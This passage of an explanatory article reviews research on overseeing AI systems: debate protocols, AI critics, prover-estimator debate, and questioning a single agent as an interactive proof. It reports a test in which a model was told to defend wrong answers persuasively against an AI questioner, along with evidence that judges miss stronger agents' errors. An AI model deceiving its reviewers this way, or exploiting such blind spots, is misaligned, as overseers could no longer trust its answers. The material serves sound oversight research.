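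More confident people were somewhat more likely to be right. Among everyone who read a debate about the statement they were judging, 61.3% were right, compared with 74.0% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. However, the statements concerned single facts, not long chains of reasoning, and the researchers wrote them themselves without having experts in each field verify them.

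The same study found mixed results with AI judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that wasn't quite statistically significant. Gemma, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Several of the larger models probably knew the facts already and had little to gain. Carro and colleagues conclude that a benefit for human judges doesn't justify using weaker models as judges.

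### When a critic adds something

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked more closely at what makes a critic useful. All their judges were AI models, so the results only suggest what might happen with people. One model answered a programming problem or a logic puzzle, and a copy of it critiqued the answer and was free to agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was right. This judge saw the whole problem, unlike the judges who couldn't read the story.

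In three of five pairings of models, the critic raised judges' scores by 7 to 16 points compared with consultancy. It made no difference in the other two. The scores averaged how well judges recognised right and wrong answers. Most of the improvement came from judges endorsing fewer wrong answers, and they rejected right ones about as often as they did in consultancy.

The critic helped only in pairings where it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims. In the two unsuccessful pairings, judges checked the answer far less often after seeing the critic's response, and treated its disagreement as an opinion to summarise. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and both conditions coincided with the use of more capable models.

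A single critique produced nearly all of the gain, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable. If the same is true of people, a useful tool could be as simple as an answer, one objection and a link to the evidence. This critic was also free to agree, which matters because a critic that has to object every time will attack sound work too, and readers then can't infer a flaw from the fact that it objected.

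### A debate about probabilities

A critic that has to name the faulty step can't do so with an obfuscated argument, whose flaw nobody is able to locate. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, which they revised in July 2026, Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues let the second AI express doubt without saying where the flaw is. The first AI, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question, and the second, the estimator, gives the probability that the true answer is yes. They continue as follows:

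1. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives probabilities for the smaller claims.
3. The protocol works out what these imply for the larger claim. If the result differs from the estimator's earlier figure in the direction the prover named, the prover gains by the size of the gap on average. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses by the same amount.
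4. The prover picks one of the smaller claims, and the process repeats.
5. Once a claim is small enough for a person to judge, the person's verdict decides the last gain or loss.

The prover also gets a starting reward that depends on how probable the estimator thinks its answer is. Later rounds count for more, so an estimator that misjudges a claim early can't protect itself by becoming honest near the end.

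Suppose a dishonest prover splits a false claim into ten parts, nine true and one false, and neither AI can tell which is false. The estimator can be certain that the whole claim is false and still give each part a 90% chance of being true. The prover has to choose a part and say whether the 90% is too low or too high. If it says "too low", it gains 0.1 when the part is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 when the part is false, so on average it gains nothing. To do better, it would have to know which part is false, and picking that part would expose the flaw.

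The researchers prove two guarantees, completeness and soundness. Completeness means that a prover earns at least a certain positive reward on average, whatever the estimator does, if it answers correctly and can support its answer with a stable argument whose parts it can also answer. Soundness concerns dishonest provers. For any prover, there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average reward close to what its share of correct answers warrants, without needing much more computing power. Soundness doesn't require a stable argument.

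An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts cause only a small doubt about its conclusion. More exactly, if each part has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have a probability of at most ρ × ε of being wrong, where ρ is fixed and preferably small. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. At least a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If each favourable study has at most a 2% chance of being wrong, the majority has at most an 8% chance of being overturned, even if the errors tend to occur together.

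A correct argument with 50 steps, all of them necessary, is much less stable, because ρ is 50. An unfair estimator could give its true conclusion only a 50% chance while giving each step 99%, and these figures can be consistent. Although the conclusion is correct, the honest prover can gain only 0.01 by challenging any one step. The protocol can't distinguish correct arguments of this kind from incorrect ones, so it rejects them when no stable alternative exists. Mathematical proofs often have this form, and the proposed remedy is to have a program such as Lean check those parts instead.

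Prover-estimator debate is a theory of how to train AI systems, and the paper contains no experiments with people. Its guarantees concern average rewards, so a reviewer can't use them to tell whether a particular answer is right. They also assume that the person's final verdict is correct. Each split must have few parts, because the estimator's work grows exponentially with the number of parts. Three of the current authors found and fixed an error in the main theorem of an earlier version, caused by a faulty definition of stability.

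### Questioning one agent as a proof

Many reviewers will have only one agent and no critic. Zhang and colleagues ask when questioning that agent could still justify accepting its claim. They start from interactive proofs in computer science, where a verifier with limited resources tests the claims of a prover with unlimited computing power. The verifier relies only on its own checks, so it doesn't have to trust the prover.

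In the classical theory, the verifier never makes a mistake. Zhang and colleagues allow for a person who sometimes does, and give four conditions:

- Each check has a known minimum chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the model replies.
- The person carries out each check correctly with a known minimum probability.
- If the claim is true, the model supplies what the check needs reliably enough.
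- Enough checks fit into the time available.

Let *x* be the chance that a check exposes a false claim if the person does it properly, and *h* the chance that they do it properly. A false claim then passes the check with probability at most 1 − *hx*. The evidence starts at 1, and each pass divides it by 1 − *hx*. If a reviewer tolerates a 5% risk of accepting a false claim, they accept the claim when the evidence reaches 1/0.05, or 20, and reject it as soon as a check fails. Asking the model for clarification may suggest where to look next, but it adds no evidence.

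One of their examples is a conference schedule with 100 requirements, such as that no speaker is in two rooms at once. If the schedule is faulty, a reviewer who picks requirements at random has at least a 1% chance per check of picking a violated one. A reviewer who does 90% of checks correctly needs more than 300 passed checks to reach 20. Checking the whole list twice would take only 200 checks and, if the second reading is as reliable as the first, would miss a lone violation 1% of the time.

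Longer reviews also give a true claim more chances to be wrongly rejected, because the reviewer may raise a false alarm or the model may reply inadequately. Smaller checks are therefore worthwhile only if they are much easier than checking the whole. In another example, a person either multiplies two grids of numbers in full or runs five quick random tests on the product. Each test exposes a wrong product at least half the time.

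| Method | Most often a wrong result passes | Least often a right result passes |
|---|---|---|
| Full multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Five quick tests | 3.3% | 91.1% |

The quick tests meet a target of 5% for wrong results, but the full multiplication doesn't. This difference depends on how difficult Zhang and colleagues assumed each method would be for a person. If they halve the assumed difficulty of the full multiplication, it meets the target too.

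Step-by-step review seldom satisfies the first condition, because nobody knows how likely reading the trace is to expose a fault. By contrast, comparing the pump agent's exchange rate with a central bank's would expose a wrong rate however well the agent defended it. The theory also gives a reason to write the checklist before the conversation starts, so that the agent's replies can't steer the reviewer away from an item on it.

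The tests of questioning used only AI models, and the verifier didn't follow the acceptance rule, so the results don't test the guarantees. Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 198 graduate-level science questions. Haiku accepted 67% of Sonnet's right first answers and 15% of its wrong ones without a change. On a harder exam, it accepted 25% of the right answers and 32% of the wrong ones, so acceptance didn't indicate that an answer was right.

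The researchers also gave Sonnet the right answers to the science questions and told it to defend wrong ones. Haiku accepted 6% of these defences, or 9% when they told Sonnet to be convincing. It accepted Sonnet's genuine mistakes more often, in 7 of 47 cases (about 15%). The questions Sonnet got wrong were probably harder than average, but the result is another reason not to assume that a reviewer who resists deliberate deception will also catch honest mistakes.

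### When the critic is wrong

AI critics often raise flawed objections. In *Counsel* (2026), people rated AI criticisms of other AI agents' work on retail and data-analysis tasks. They judged 43% to 63% of the criticisms fully right, depending on the critic and the task. Some of the others pointed to the right place but gave poor reasons, and some objected to steps that were fine.

People may accept such objections anyway. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026) describes a company's review of AI-made video advertisements. When reviewers could see an AI's findings, a majority of them marked the product as wrong in 58% of scenes. When the findings were hidden, reviewers marked 26% of the same scenes on average. A majority and an average aren't directly comparable, and the figures don't show which verdicts were right, so the AI's findings may have helped reviewers notice real faults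 or led them to mark faults that weren't there.

Experts can overlook an AI reviewer's mistakes too. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked the judgments that three AI agents made about teaching videos. Some of these judgments contained planted errors. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct judgments. They caught 51% of the errors where the AI reported something that wasn't there, but only 40% of those where it missed something.

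A critic that misses a flaw may do more harm than one that raises a false objection, because it gives the reader nothing to check. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) compared three AI judges' verdicts on different agents' failed attempts to fix the same software problems. All three were more likely to approve failed attempts by stronger agents. The paper doesn't treat this as a general law, and its tests don't support the idea that the agents' own reports persuaded the judges. Still, a critic that worked well with an older agent may miss more of a newer, stronger agent's errors.

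Suppose a reviewer working alone catches 20% of persuasive errors, and accepts 80% of the valid objections that a critic raises. The overall detection rate depends on the critic and on whether the reviewer keeps looking:

| | Reviewer still searches | Reviewer leaves the search to the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Critic spots 60% of errors | 58% | 48% |
| Critic spots 10% of errors | 26% | 8% |

These invented figures assume that the reviewer's own search is equally likely to find the error whether or not the critic has spotted it. A good critic more than doubles the detection rate even if the reviewer stops searching. A critic with the same blind spots as the agent adds little, and reviewers who rely on it catch fewer errors than they would alone.

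Using a different model as the critic may reduce the overlap. Carro and colleagues tested panels of seven AI judges. Panels made up of copies of one model gave up a correct minority view 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. For panels of different models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. The researchers also gave the mixed panels different personas, so the mix of models may not account for all of the improvement.

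Different models can still make the same mistake if they read the same evidence. A critic from another developer that checked the pump comparison against the company's spreadsheet would find the €0.85 rate there and approve step three. To find the error, it would have to look up the rate in another source, and then show the buyer that source.
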